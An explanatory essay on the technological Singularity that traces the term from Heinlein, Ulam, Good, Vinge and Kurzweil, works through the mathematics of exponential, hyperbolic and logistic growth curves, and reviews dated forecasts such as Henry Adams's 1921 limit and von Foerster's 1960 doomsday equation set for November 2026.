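# The Singularity as a vertical curve of scientific progress, and the criticism that it retells Frankenstein

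## What the Singularity claim says and where it came from

The Singularity is a predicted moment in the near future when scientific and technical progress becomes so fast that its curve turns vertical or people can no longer foresee what comes next. The reasoning starts from the observation that progress speeds up further progress. Better instruments improve science, which in turn produces better instruments, and the gaps between large changes get shorter. Proponents extend this trend until the gaps shrink to almost nothing, which the best-known of them expect by about the middle of the twenty-first century. Many also say the Singularity will bring benefits such as an end to ageing and material plenty for everyone. Critics doubt that progress will follow this curve, and some add that the idea retells an old plot in which something people made escapes their control.

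The word comes from mathematics. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes a mathematical singularity as a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving useful results. For example, if you divide 1 by smaller and smaller numbers, the answer grows without limit as the divisor nears zero, and at zero there is no answer. Similarly, in the theory of black holes, the equations imply that all the mass is in a vanishingly small volume at the centre. Writers on technology borrowed the word from both mathematics and physics, and did not all use it in the same sense.

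### Three meanings of one word

Read literally, "Singularity" describes a graph of progress with a vertical asymptote, a vertical line (here a date) that the curve approaches but never crosses as it rises without limit. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter critical of the idea, explains the word this way, with the rate of progress as the quantity on the graph. Whether a curve has a vertical asymptote depends on its equation, and even an extremely steep curve may not have one.

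Other writers use "singularity" to mean a point beyond which prediction fails. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who did most to spread the term, told *Wired* in 1995 that he called the event a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". This meaning doesn't require any quantity to become infinite.

The remaining meaning is the intelligence explosion, the British statistician I. J. Good's idea that a machine able to design better machines would start a rapid series of improvements. This describes what would cause the improvements but does not specify the shape of the resulting curve.

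Each of these can be true without the others. Suppose that human researchers, without thinking machines, kept halving the time they needed to double the stock of knowledge. Their curve would have a vertical asymptote at a date that anyone could calculate in advance, and the right equation would give good forecasts until then. The equation has no defined value at that date, and here the vertical curve does come close to being a horizon. But only that one equation has failed, most likely because it left something out, such as a resource that runs short.

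The horizon can also stand alone. The science-fiction writer Robert A. Heinlein gave an example in a letter of March 1946, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick copied to a mailing list under the title *Heinlein (1946) on the Singularity* (Broderick, 2002). Heinlein saw two possibilities. One was a peace in which technical progress would accelerate so much that "only short range predictions can hope to be reasonably accurate". The other was an atomic war that would destroy the technological structure for a long time, followed by a renaissance whose nature he could not predict. The long-term future is unpredictable in both cases, even though the curve of progress falls in the second.

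An intelligence explosion could be slow. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of his main essay with comments he added in 2003, Vinge (2013) distinguishes a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman machines take over within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" that lasts decades and perhaps more than a century. He thought the slow version would be much easier to plan for, which suggests he didn't think every intelligence explosion would put an end to foresight.

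The meanings can conflict. In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, extends his trend lines past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. If Vinge is right that nobody can predict what happens after that arrival, Kurzweil has no basis for extending them. So it matters which meaning a piece of evidence supports. A machine that improves its own design is evidence for Good's idea, but on its own it is little evidence of a vertical curve.

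### From Heinlein's graph to Kurzweil's books

The graph that later enthusiasts' arguments most resemble appears in *Where To?* (Heinlein, 1952). Heinlein wrote the essay for *Cosmopolitan* in 1949 and 1950, and according to the Heinlein Archive it appeared in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in February 1952 only after a rejection. He first describes a suburban house of the year 2000, then calls his own gadgets timid. To show why, he draws a solid line for the previous hundred years and names it "the curve of human achievement". The curve represents a mixture of power use, speed of transport, numbers of scientific and technical workers, miles travelled per person, advances in mathematics and the growth of knowledge.

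Four dotted lines continue the curve. Line 1 shows progress about to stop, which Heinlein takes to be the common-sense view. His example is a patent official who resigned because he thought everything had already been invented. Line 2 bends over into diminishing returns. Line 3 is a tangent, with progress continuing at its present rate, and Heinlein says only "very daring minds" go that far. He chooses line 4, which rises "indefinitely with increasing steepness", because he sees no mathematical, scientific or historical reason to expect anything else.

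Heinlein's essay is the ancestor of the vertical curve, but it does not quite contain one. He used neither "exponential" nor "infinite", and a curve can keep getting steeper with or without a vertical asymptote. His only number for line 4 is that the next fifty years would bring changes at least eight times as great as the last fifty. If the ratio were exactly eight in every half-century, the curve would be exponential, doubling about every seventeen years, and would never turn vertical. Heinlein also did not have an intelligence explosion in mind. He expected electronic "brains" to speed up technical progress "the way a war does", but he listed manlike robots with manlike reactions among the things we would not get soon, if ever.

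His specific predictions give some idea of how well line 4 worked as a guide. He correctly predicted a telephone that fits in a handbag, but he also expected intelligent life on Mars and, by the end of the century, a first starship under construction. In the same issue, L. Sprague de Camp surveyed older prophecies and judged their success rate "little greater than that to be expected by luck". He thought it looked better only because people remember the hits.

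The word "singularity", in this sense, comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found computing and game theory and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and changing the way people live. Ulam writes that the human race seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. He describes the conversation in only one sentence, doesn't date it, and summarizes it without quotation marks, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word.

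The meaning is closest to the horizon. Ulam did not mention a superhuman machine or say that anything becomes infinite or exponential. In mathematics, a function near an "essential singularity" takes almost every possible value repeatedly, rather than simply growing to infinity, but Ulam may not have meant the phrase so exactly. In the sentence just before, he quoted von Neumann directly on a quite different future, in which "the present curiosities in science may cease" and people's minds turn to other things. Later writers rarely quote that sentence, though they constantly quote the one about the singularity.

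The idea of a machine that designs better machines came from Good. In a contribution to *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) argued that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and then there would be "an explosive development in science". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called this the "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. In the passage that defines the explosion, he said that machines would leave human intelligence far behind but did not describe a curve,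 and almost any rising curve could produce that result.

Platt (1965) expected the steep curves of technical progress to level off. He accepted that many indices of technical achievement had been rising exponentially for years, but compared them to a colony of bacteria, which doubles with each generation until it begins to exhaust its food. He also used the comparison of a boy, who does not grow forever and whose accomplishments come after he has stopped growing.

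Vinge used Ulam's word for what would follow from Good's machine. He recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. His "first in-print fling" with the subject, as he calls it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, followed in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* gives that article as its earliest citation for the term. Vinge wrote there that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In this account, the intelligence explosion creates a horizon we can't see past. The comparison comes from physics and doesn't involve a growth curve. Vinge was worried partly as a novelist, because he could no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead without putting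 a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

Ten years later he gave a fuller version at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes the change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and as a point where old models have to be discarded. He seems to have meant "exponential" in the everyday sense of very fast. He lists four possible routes to the Singularity: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

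Vinge also distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who, he thought, had been talking about normal progress. For Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. On Heinlein's line 4, people can keep inventing things themselves, faster and faster, without a Singularity in Vinge's sense.

Broderick named his 1997 book *The Spike* after the shape of the curve. Its subtitle, *Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future*, adds the idea of the horizon. He expected an upheaval unprecedented in human history around 2050, or maybe even 2030, and adopted the name "technological singularity" for it. The sentence in which he gives those dates does not call the growth exponential or infinite.

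Kurzweil made the growth curve the main argument. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) holds that technological change is exponential and that people misjudge the future because they imagine it as a straight line. It predicts that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contrasts this "intuitive linear view" with a "historical exponential view". His magazine article *Reinventing humanity* (2006) defines the Singularity as a future period in which change is so fast and far-reaching that it alters human existence irreversibly. Kurzweil therefore describes a very steep curve rather than a vertical one, since the progress he predicts is finite and the Singularity lasts for a period of time.

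Business Insider quotes Kurzweil as writing that growth will "appear to explode into infinity", at least to people today, whose view he calls limited and linear. On this account, the vertical curve describes how growth looks to people who cannot keep up with it.

He also wrote that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess follows a series of shrinking doublings to the fifteenth, about 27 years out, and finds that it takes 0.00084 of a year, or roughly eight hours. Bess calls this a palpable absurdity and blames the nature of exponential trends. That cannot be quite right, because the absurdity comes from the shrinking doubling times, and an ordinary exponential has a constant doubling time.

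The definitions from 1952 to 2005 give little support to the literal meaning of "singularity", a date at which progress becomes infinite. Heinlein and Kurzweil described steep curves, Ulam and Vinge described a limit to foresight, and Good described a cause. The idea of such a date came mostly from readers.

### What people are arguing about

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. It concerns what is desirable, so a transhumanist can expect no Singularity, or expect one and dread it. Still, the two ideas have been linked for decades. Kurzweil's Singularity includes a merger of human and machine intelligence, and *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) reprints Vinge's essay among its classic texts, although Vinge thought the time after the Singularity could be "pretty bad" and considered human extinction possible.

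The Frankenstein criticism takes its name from Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, in which a young scientist gives life to a creature, abandons it and loses the people closest to him to its revenge. In the Frankenstein plot, an ambitious maker creates a being with a will of its own, loses control of it and comes to harm. Critics see the same plot in the Singularity. They can point out that Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it, and that Heinlein, Vinge and Broderick all wrote science fiction. Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) says that asking whether Kurzweil's idea is accurate mistakes the nature of prophecy, whose worth lies in what it reveals about the prophet's view of human beings. Defenders can answer that a dated forecast is either right or wrong, regardless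 of which story it resembles.

### The word in 2026

By 2026 several people in the technology business were saying that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now in the singularity", and called it part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. Elon Musk also claimed that month that it had arrived. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated its start to 1 January, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun in 2026. Altman, Musk and Clark all help to run companies that sell AI, which is a reason for some caution about their claims. They also cannot mean a vertical asymptote, since nobody can be some months into one. They seem to mean a stretch of very fast change, which is close to Kurzweil's definition and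 far from Vinge's unknowable one. Telling the Future, a newsletter on forecasting, still used the older sense in the autumn of 2026, when it discussed Vinge's superhuman machines and the danger of losing control of them. After going through that year's incidents of AI agents breaking into other people's computers, its author wrote that he did not know whether a singularity was approaching and was more worried about the few years before it.

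## Which growth curves become vertical and which only look steep

The exponential growth that Altman and Kurzweil talk about never becomes vertical, however steep it gets. A quantity becomes infinite at a particular date only if its percentage growth rate keeps rising, and rises fast enough. Equations that give the speed of growth at each moment show the difference most clearly.

Here x is the quantity, for example the stock of scientific knowledge, and dx/dt is the speed at which it grows. Every curve below starts at x = 1 with a growth rate of 2% a year.

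### Four equations

Linear growth adds the same amount each year:

dx/dt = c

Here c is 0.02. The first doubling takes 50 years and the second takes 100, because the fixed amount added each year is a shrinking share of the total.

Exponential growth adds the same percentage each year:

dx/dt = k·x, which gives x = x₀·exp(kt)

Here k is 0.02 and x₀ is the starting value. Each doubling takes about 35 years, however large x becomes. In the old story of the chessboard, which Kurzweil retells, one grain of rice doubles from square to square until the total is 18 million trillion grains. That total is still finite, and so is x at every date.

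Hyperbolic growth, in its simplest form, depends on the square of the quantity:

dx/dt = k·x², which gives x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t)

The percentage growth rate is now k·x, so it rises as x does. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) distinguishes the two curves by their growth rate, which is constant in exponential growth and proportional to size in hyperbolic growth. In the example, x grows at 4% a year once it has doubled and at 8% once it has doubled again. The bottom of the fraction, 1 − 0.02t, shrinks to zero in year 50, and x becomes infinite.

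Logistic growth has a ceiling, M:

dx/dt = r·x·(M − x)

While x is small, M − x hardly changes, so the curve is almost exponential. As x nears M, growth slows toward zero. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies this equation to knowledge in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), for the case where nature holds only a finite number of useful facts. He also notes that some writers use "singularity" for the midpoint of this curve, where growth begins to slow, even though the curve has no vertical asymptote.

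### How infinitely many doublings fit into fifty years

In the hyperbolic example, x takes 25 years to go from 1 to 2, then 12.5 years to reach 4, then 6.25 years to reach 8. Each doubling takes half the time left before year 50, so the sum 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … gets as close to 50 as you like but never passes it. After twenty doublings, x is above a million, with about 25 minutes to go. *Positive Feedback, Memory and the Predictability of Earthquakes* calls this infinite number of doublings in a finite time "the essence of a finite-time singularity".

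The square is not essential. Take the general equation

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

where e measures how strongly the size of x feeds back into its growth rate. To solve it, divide both sides by x^(1+e) and add up the growth from the start to time t:

(1/x₀^e − 1/x^e)/e = k·t

If e is above zero, then 1/x^e shrinks to nothing as x grows without limit. What remains gives the time at which x becomes infinite:

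T = 1/(e·k·x₀^e)

With e = 1, the curve becomes vertical after 1/0.02, or 50 years. With e = 0.1, it takes 500 years. The formula fails at e = 0 because the sum becomes a logarithm, which has no upper limit, and the curve is an ordinary exponential. If e is negative, x grows more slowly than an exponential. Any positive e, however small, produces a vertical asymptote at a finite time.

Weak feedback is easy to miss. With e = 0.1 and an initial growth rate of 2% a year, x takes 33.5 years to double, and each later doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. After 250 years, halfway to the point where x becomes infinite, x has grown about a thousandfold, but its growth rate has only risen to 4%.

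The date is also sensitive to small errors in e. If e is really 0.05, the 500 years become 1,000. The date depends on the starting value too, which is why Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, call such a singularity "movable". They also give an equation in which the growth rate becomes infinite at the critical date while the population stays finite, so a curve can turn vertical at a finite height.

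Shrinking doubling times do not by themselves make a curve vertical. In Kurzweil's "double" exponential, for example, the growth rate also grows exponentially. If the 2% rate in the example itself rises by 2% a year, the doublings take about 26, 17, 13 and 10 years. These times shrink towards zero, but eventually they do so roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series has no upper limit, so the total time taken by the doublings also grows without limit, and x is finite at every date. Kurzweil says in his 2001 essay that growth rates "remain finite".

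Some of Kurzweil's critics have attributed a vertical asymptote to him anyway. In *Appendix L*, Bess treats two of his intervals, fourteen years and then seven, as doublings and continues "and so on". If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the curve is hyperbolic. But if the intervals measure equal amounts of progress instead of doublings, an exponential curve begins in much the same way. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil estimates, successive batches of twenty years' progress at the starting rate take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The second interval is about half the first, but each later one is well over half the one before it.

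### What an infinite answer means

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten writes that he knows of no theoretical basis for a literal singularity and that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The second claim seems too strong. Paul Christiano replied in a comment that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over long periods. He gave the example of population, whose growth rate rose from 0.001% to 1% a year, but he didn't expect growth rates to rise indefinitely.

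*Financial bubbles* (2014) describes a physical case, a droplet about to fall. As the droplet's neck gets thinner, it thins faster, and the equations have a finite-time singularity at the moment the neck breaks. Nothing infinite happens to the water; the drop falls, and different equations apply from then on.

Sandberg makes a similar point about economics. He describes a paper that rules out any equation in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, leaving only exponential growth. He thinks this goes too far, since a model can fit well for a long time before something it leaves out becomes dominant. He quotes Johansen and Sornette, who say that singularities are idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Sandberg says that few people, if any, find literally infinite progress plausible.

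Correcting a model's errors does not always remove its vertical asymptote. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) adds a small positive feedback to exponential growth, simplifies the equation and solves it. If the basic rate is 2% and the feedback at first adds only a hundredth of that, the solution becomes infinite in year 231. The paper correctly warns that the simplification holds only while the feedback is small, and so breaks down as the date approaches. But the unsimplified equation grows even faster and becomes infinite in about year 202. Removing the asymptote requires something that weakens the feedback, such as a shortage.

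### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil writes that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable until "the knee of the curve", after which it "turns explosive". Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, objects that the curve has no such point. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he drew the same exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

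The 2% example behaves the same way. On a chart from year 0 to year 350, with the vertical axis just tall enough to fit the curve, it runs along the bottom and reaches a tenth of the chart's height only in year 235. If the chart ends at year 175 instead, with the vertical axis shortened to match, the same curve reaches a tenth of the height in year 60, where the first chart looked flat. The bend always appears about 115 years before the right-hand edge because x takes that long to grow tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the curve is a straight line.

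In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006), Kevin Kelly argued that if "singularity" means the near-vertical end of a plotted exponential, one appears at the end of any such chart, whatever the date. By his account, Benjamin Franklin could have found one in 1800. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and said that he did not mean infinity. He argued that the same doubling matters more at a higher level. In his example, only a few thousand scientists were interested when the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, but growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world.

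This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the knee depend on the level at which a technology begins to matter to society, which you can't tell from the curve alone. Kelly's argument works only for exponentials. Redrawing the hyperbolic example would move its apparent bend, but the asymptote would stay at year 50.

The word "asymptotic" adds to the confusion because an asymptote can be vertical or horizontal. "Asymptotic" progress may mean progress that shoots up towards a date, like the hyperbolic curve, which has a vertical asymptote at year 50. It can also mean progress that levels off, like the logistic curve, which has a horizontal asymptote at its ceiling. Exponential growth fits neither meaning, since its only asymptote is a horizontal one at zero, in the distant past.

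### Why the data rarely settle it

The curves look very similar at first. This table gives the value of x in the example, with a ceiling of 10 for the logistic curve.

| Curve | Year 10 | Year 25 | Year 49 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.98 | 3.00 |
| Logistic | 1.22 | 1.62 | 2.48 | 5.06 |
| Exponential | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.66 | 7.39 |
| Hyperbolic, e = 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.67 | 2.81 | 9.31 |
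| Double exponential | 1.25 | 1.91 | 5.28 | 595 |
| Hyperbolic, e = 1 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 50.0 | infinite since year 50 |

After ten years, all six curves are within about 4% of one another. After 25 years, the logistic curve, which will level off at 10, and the weaker hyperbolic curve, which will become infinite, still differ by only 3%. Measurements of something as vague as scientific progress are unlikely to be accurate enough to distinguish them.

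A good statistical fit is weaker evidence that growth is exponential than it seems. Kurzweil prints R², a measure of correlation with a maximum of 1, beside his exponential fits. Modis points out that a steep straight line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly, because they rise in step, though either would describe the other very badly. An ordinary fitting procedure would never choose the flat line, but even a proper fit can mislead. Fitting the best exponential on a logarithmic scale to the first 25 years of the hyperbolic example with e = 1 gives an R² of 0.99, although that curve becomes infinite after another 25 years.

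*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) compares two curves for the growth of the US economy using chi-square, Modis's preferred measure of fit. Chi-square adds up the squared gaps between curve and data, so a lower score is better. The logistic curve scores 1,112, and the exponential that Kurzweil saw there scores 3,250. This is decent evidence that growth had slowed relative to a pure exponential, but weaker evidence of a ceiling. The logistic equation has an extra adjustable number and becomes an exponential when the ceiling is very high, so it can always fit at least as well. And other curves slow down without levelling off.

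His example of American oil shows how long an exponential and a logistic curve can look alike. Both fit the country's cumulative production from 1859 to 1951 about equally well. By then, he estimates, the country had produced around 20% of its eventual total.

It can be just as hard to tell a double exponential from a hyperbola. Kurzweil writes that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of his 2001 essay. If you date the first two figures to the middle of their periods and the last to 2001, the doubling time falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, as in a double exponential. If you instead date the last figure to the middle of 1966–2001, the doubling time falls in a nearly straight line, as in a hyperbola, and reaches zero around 2010. Computing power would have become infinite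 at that date, which has already passed. Three figures are too few to decide between the two curves.

### One S-curve or a stack of them

Modis's main claim is that natural growth is always S-shaped: "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves". He argues that growth depends on both how much there already is and how much room is left, as with rabbits in a fenced field or a rumour that runs out of people who haven't heard it.

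His record with such curves is mixed. He fitted a curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 that showed them levelling off at 2.3% of all deaths, and he reports that the rise was essentially over by 1995, after which deaths declined. But a chart of world energy from the same year showed natural gas steadily replacing oil, and twenty years later coal still had the share expected for gas. For world population, he gets a ceiling of 9 billion from twentieth-century data and 1.75 trillion from data going back to the time of Christ. So even if all growth ends in an S-curve, it may be very hard to predict when it will level off.

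Modis nevertheless tries to estimate how much growth is left. Once a logistic curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, it differs from the matching exponential by 15%, which is enough for most people to notice. Growth that still looks exponential should therefore have at least a sevenfold increase left. He also assumes that nothing below 10% of its final size can seriously affect society, comparing it to a seedling that a rabbit can still eat. On this reasoning, a technology at its "knee" has roughly a tenfold increase left, far too little for Kurzweil's forecasts.

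This argument depends mostly on the 10% rule, and a comparison with seedlings is weak support for it. The knee is also a problem, since Modis himself calls it subjective. He treated the current level of computer chips as the knee in both 2006 and 2012, though he put that level at about 3% of their ceiling the first time and 12.5% the second.

Kurzweil had already answered the general objection in an exchange with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that people then switch to a new technology with its own S-curve, and that the successive curves add up to continued exponential growth. Computing had gone through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits next.

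A series of technologies that each level off can together produce a vertical curve, but stacking them doesn't guarantee it. Suppose each technology multiplies performance by ten before it levels off. If each takes twenty years, the overall curve is exponential. If each takes half as long as the last, the times are 20, 10, 5 years and so on, and performance becomes infinite after 40 years. If instead the improvements shrink, with each factor the square root of the one before (10, then 3.2, then 1.8), the overall curve levels off below a hundredfold improvement, however many technologies follow.

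Modis expects growth to follow an S-curve and level off. He argues that small S-curves fit inside a larger one, and cites the stable chemical elements, which were discovered in four phases over three centuries. In his model the small curves are longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter near its end, so a technology whose products replace one another faster and faster may have little growth left. Kurzweil treats the same shortening as a sign of acceleration. To tell which is right, you would need to measure how much each new technology improves on the last as well as how soon it arrives.

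Modis, in *there will be no singularity extended* (2011), adds that slow periods separate successive curves, and he rules out runaway exponential trends before the middle of this century. Slow periods would make progress uneven, but it could still be exponential on average. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil says that extending an exponential trend is valid only if the technologies needed to continue it are available and will not saturate. A past series of successful replacements is some reason to expect another, but you can't tell from the curve whether anyone will find it.

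## Predictions that put a date on the vertical limit

A few writers have calculated when a curve of human progress should end. The best-known date was 13 November 2026, and an older one was in 1921, so both can now be compared with what happened.

### Henry Adams and the square-root rule

"The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay by the American historian Henry Adams, is dated 1 January 1909 and appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Adams treated human thought as a current that passes through phases, as ice turns into water and then steam, and he wanted a law for how long each phase lasts.

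He first compared history to a comet, which gravity speeds up as it falls towards the sun. He drew the path of the comet of 1843 as a possible model, but gave it up because the comet accelerates too slowly. He estimated that society commanded a thousand times as much force in 1900 as in 1800, and that this force had "doubled ten times over". The two figures agree, since ten doublings make 1,024, but doubling every ten years is ordinary exponential growth.

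Adams turned to electricity for something faster, using what he called the "law of squares", in which each phase's average motion is the square of the previous phase's. Physics has no such law. Electric force weakens with the square of distance, which has nothing to do with how one period of history follows another. Adams said the comparison did not need to be sound as long as it was convenient.

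Applied to time, the rule makes each phase last the square root of the number of years in the previous phase. Adams gave the Mechanical Phase, which began with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The Religious Phase before it would then have lasted 300², or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase after it would last √300, or 17.3 years (Adams wrote seventeen and a half), and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase, named after the ether that physicists of the time thought carried light, would last √17.5, or 4.2 years, and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

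Adams also tried a Mechanical Phase that lasted a hundred years longer, for a total of 400 years. The next two phases then take √400 = 20 years and √20 ≈ 4.5 years, and the end comes in about 2025. He called the effect on the length of the last phase negligible. That phase grows by only about four months, but the final date moves by more than a century.

His arithmetic is correct, but the rule's result depends on the unit of time, and nothing in the argument favours years over months or centuries. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60 months, or five years. The square root of 60 is 7.7 months, so thought would have reached its limit in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. If you count in centuries, the square root of 3 is 1.73 centuries, the next root is 1.32 centuries, and the limit moves to about 2205.

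The rule doesn't produce a vertical asymptote either, because repeated square roots approach 1, not zero. After the 4.2-year phase, the next three would last 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and every later one would last at least a year. The series ends in 1921 only because Adams stopped naming phases.

He was fairly open about how little he knew of what came next. The current of thought might stop, leaving a very long stationary period, or people might gain control of "cosmic forces", with results as surprising as water turning to vapour. He left it to physicists to find better values.

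### The doomsday equation

Half a century later, *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in the journal *Science*, fitted a curve to actual estimates of world population. Heinz von Foerster worked on cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, at the University of Illinois, and Mora and Amiot were his students.

They began with the equation for exponential growth, with N for the population:

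dN/dt = a·N

Here a is births minus deaths per person per year. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. This assumption gives the logistic curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well.

Von Foerster and his students argued that people differ because they can communicate. Creatures that cannot do so compete with one another, but people can form coalitions until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might then be better at removing dangers and improving living conditions. On that assumption a rises with N:

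a = a₀·N^(1/k)

The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

and N becomes infinite at the date t₀, which they called doomsday.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day, after discarding those that seemed to copy other sources. The best fit gave t₀ = 2026.87, K = 179 billion and k = 0.990, with a typical error of about 7%. Since k is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola, whose doublings each take half the time left. (The article prints 0.445 for this fraction, but its own formula gives 0.50.)

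The decimal 0.87 corresponds to mid-November. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. The day can't have been a serious estimate, because the fit had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, from 2021 to 2032.

To support the date, the article argued that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years using the population figures available in his time, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 the margin was about ten years. The margins shrank partly because doomsday was getting closer. As a share of the time remaining, they improved much less, from about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth to about a seventh for Napoleon and the 1960 forecast.

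Extended backwards, the curve reaches a population of one about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers at the time of the paper thought the universe was only some 24 billion years old. The paper presents this as a bit of fun and notes that its assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back.

They concluded that people should control population before the equation could come true. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which at that time would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

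### The curve was not exponential

Many news reports about the date got the mathematics wrong. *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), on the Hungarian site Origo, said that von Foerster expected the population to grow exponentially to infinity. *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026), on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, said that the number of people would have become infinite if mid-century growth rates had stayed the same. Growth at a constant rate is exponential and never reaches infinity, and the 1960 article contrasts its curve with exponential growth. *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026), from Czech public television's ČT24, correctly described the growth as faster than exponential.

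The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, growing at about 1.5% a year. At that constant rate, the population would have reached about 7.5 billion on doomsday, rather than infinity. The actual population in the autumn of 2026 was around 8.3 billion, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Exponential growth from the formula's own 1960 figures would have been a decent forecast.

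### What critics said, and what the population did

The article was an immediate sensation. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced von Foerster as the latest person to warn of extinction, though with "earnest and scholarly equations". Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to attack the work. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), by the historian Alan MacEachern, quotes the words "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" from their letters. Von Foerster and his co-authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion.

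The curve had to fail for biological reasons well before its last day. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until that day, which makes 53% a year at the start of 2025. Women and girls are about half the population, so even if nobody died, they would have had to average more than one birth each that year, counting those of every age.

It is hard to say whether von Foerster meant the equation seriously. Drawing on von Foerster's papers, MacEachern reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that *Science* once sent him a letter it planned to print. Von Foerster took the letter for criticism and answered with a withering rebuttal, then learned it was a joke and had to rewrite his reply in a hurry. Others took the equation at face value. SciTechDaily reports that textbooks repeated it into the 1980s, and that in 1963 a chemical-industry witness used it to tell a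 Canadian parliamentary committee why the world needed pesticides.

The forecasts were good for a while. This is how the formula compares with the actual population. The figures for 1975 and 2000 come from Blu Radio's *El estudio científico de 1960 que revela la fecha exacta* (2026), and the figure for 2020 comes from Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto's *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025).

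| Year | Years left | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 51.87 | 3.6 billion | 3.97 billion |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 billion | 6.25 billion |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

In 1975 the world's population was higher than the formula predicted. The prediction was about 10% too high by 2000 and more than three times too high by 2020. SciTechDaily says the population and the formula diverged around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The formula gives about 5.6 billion for that year, close to the actual population, so the two accounts differ little.

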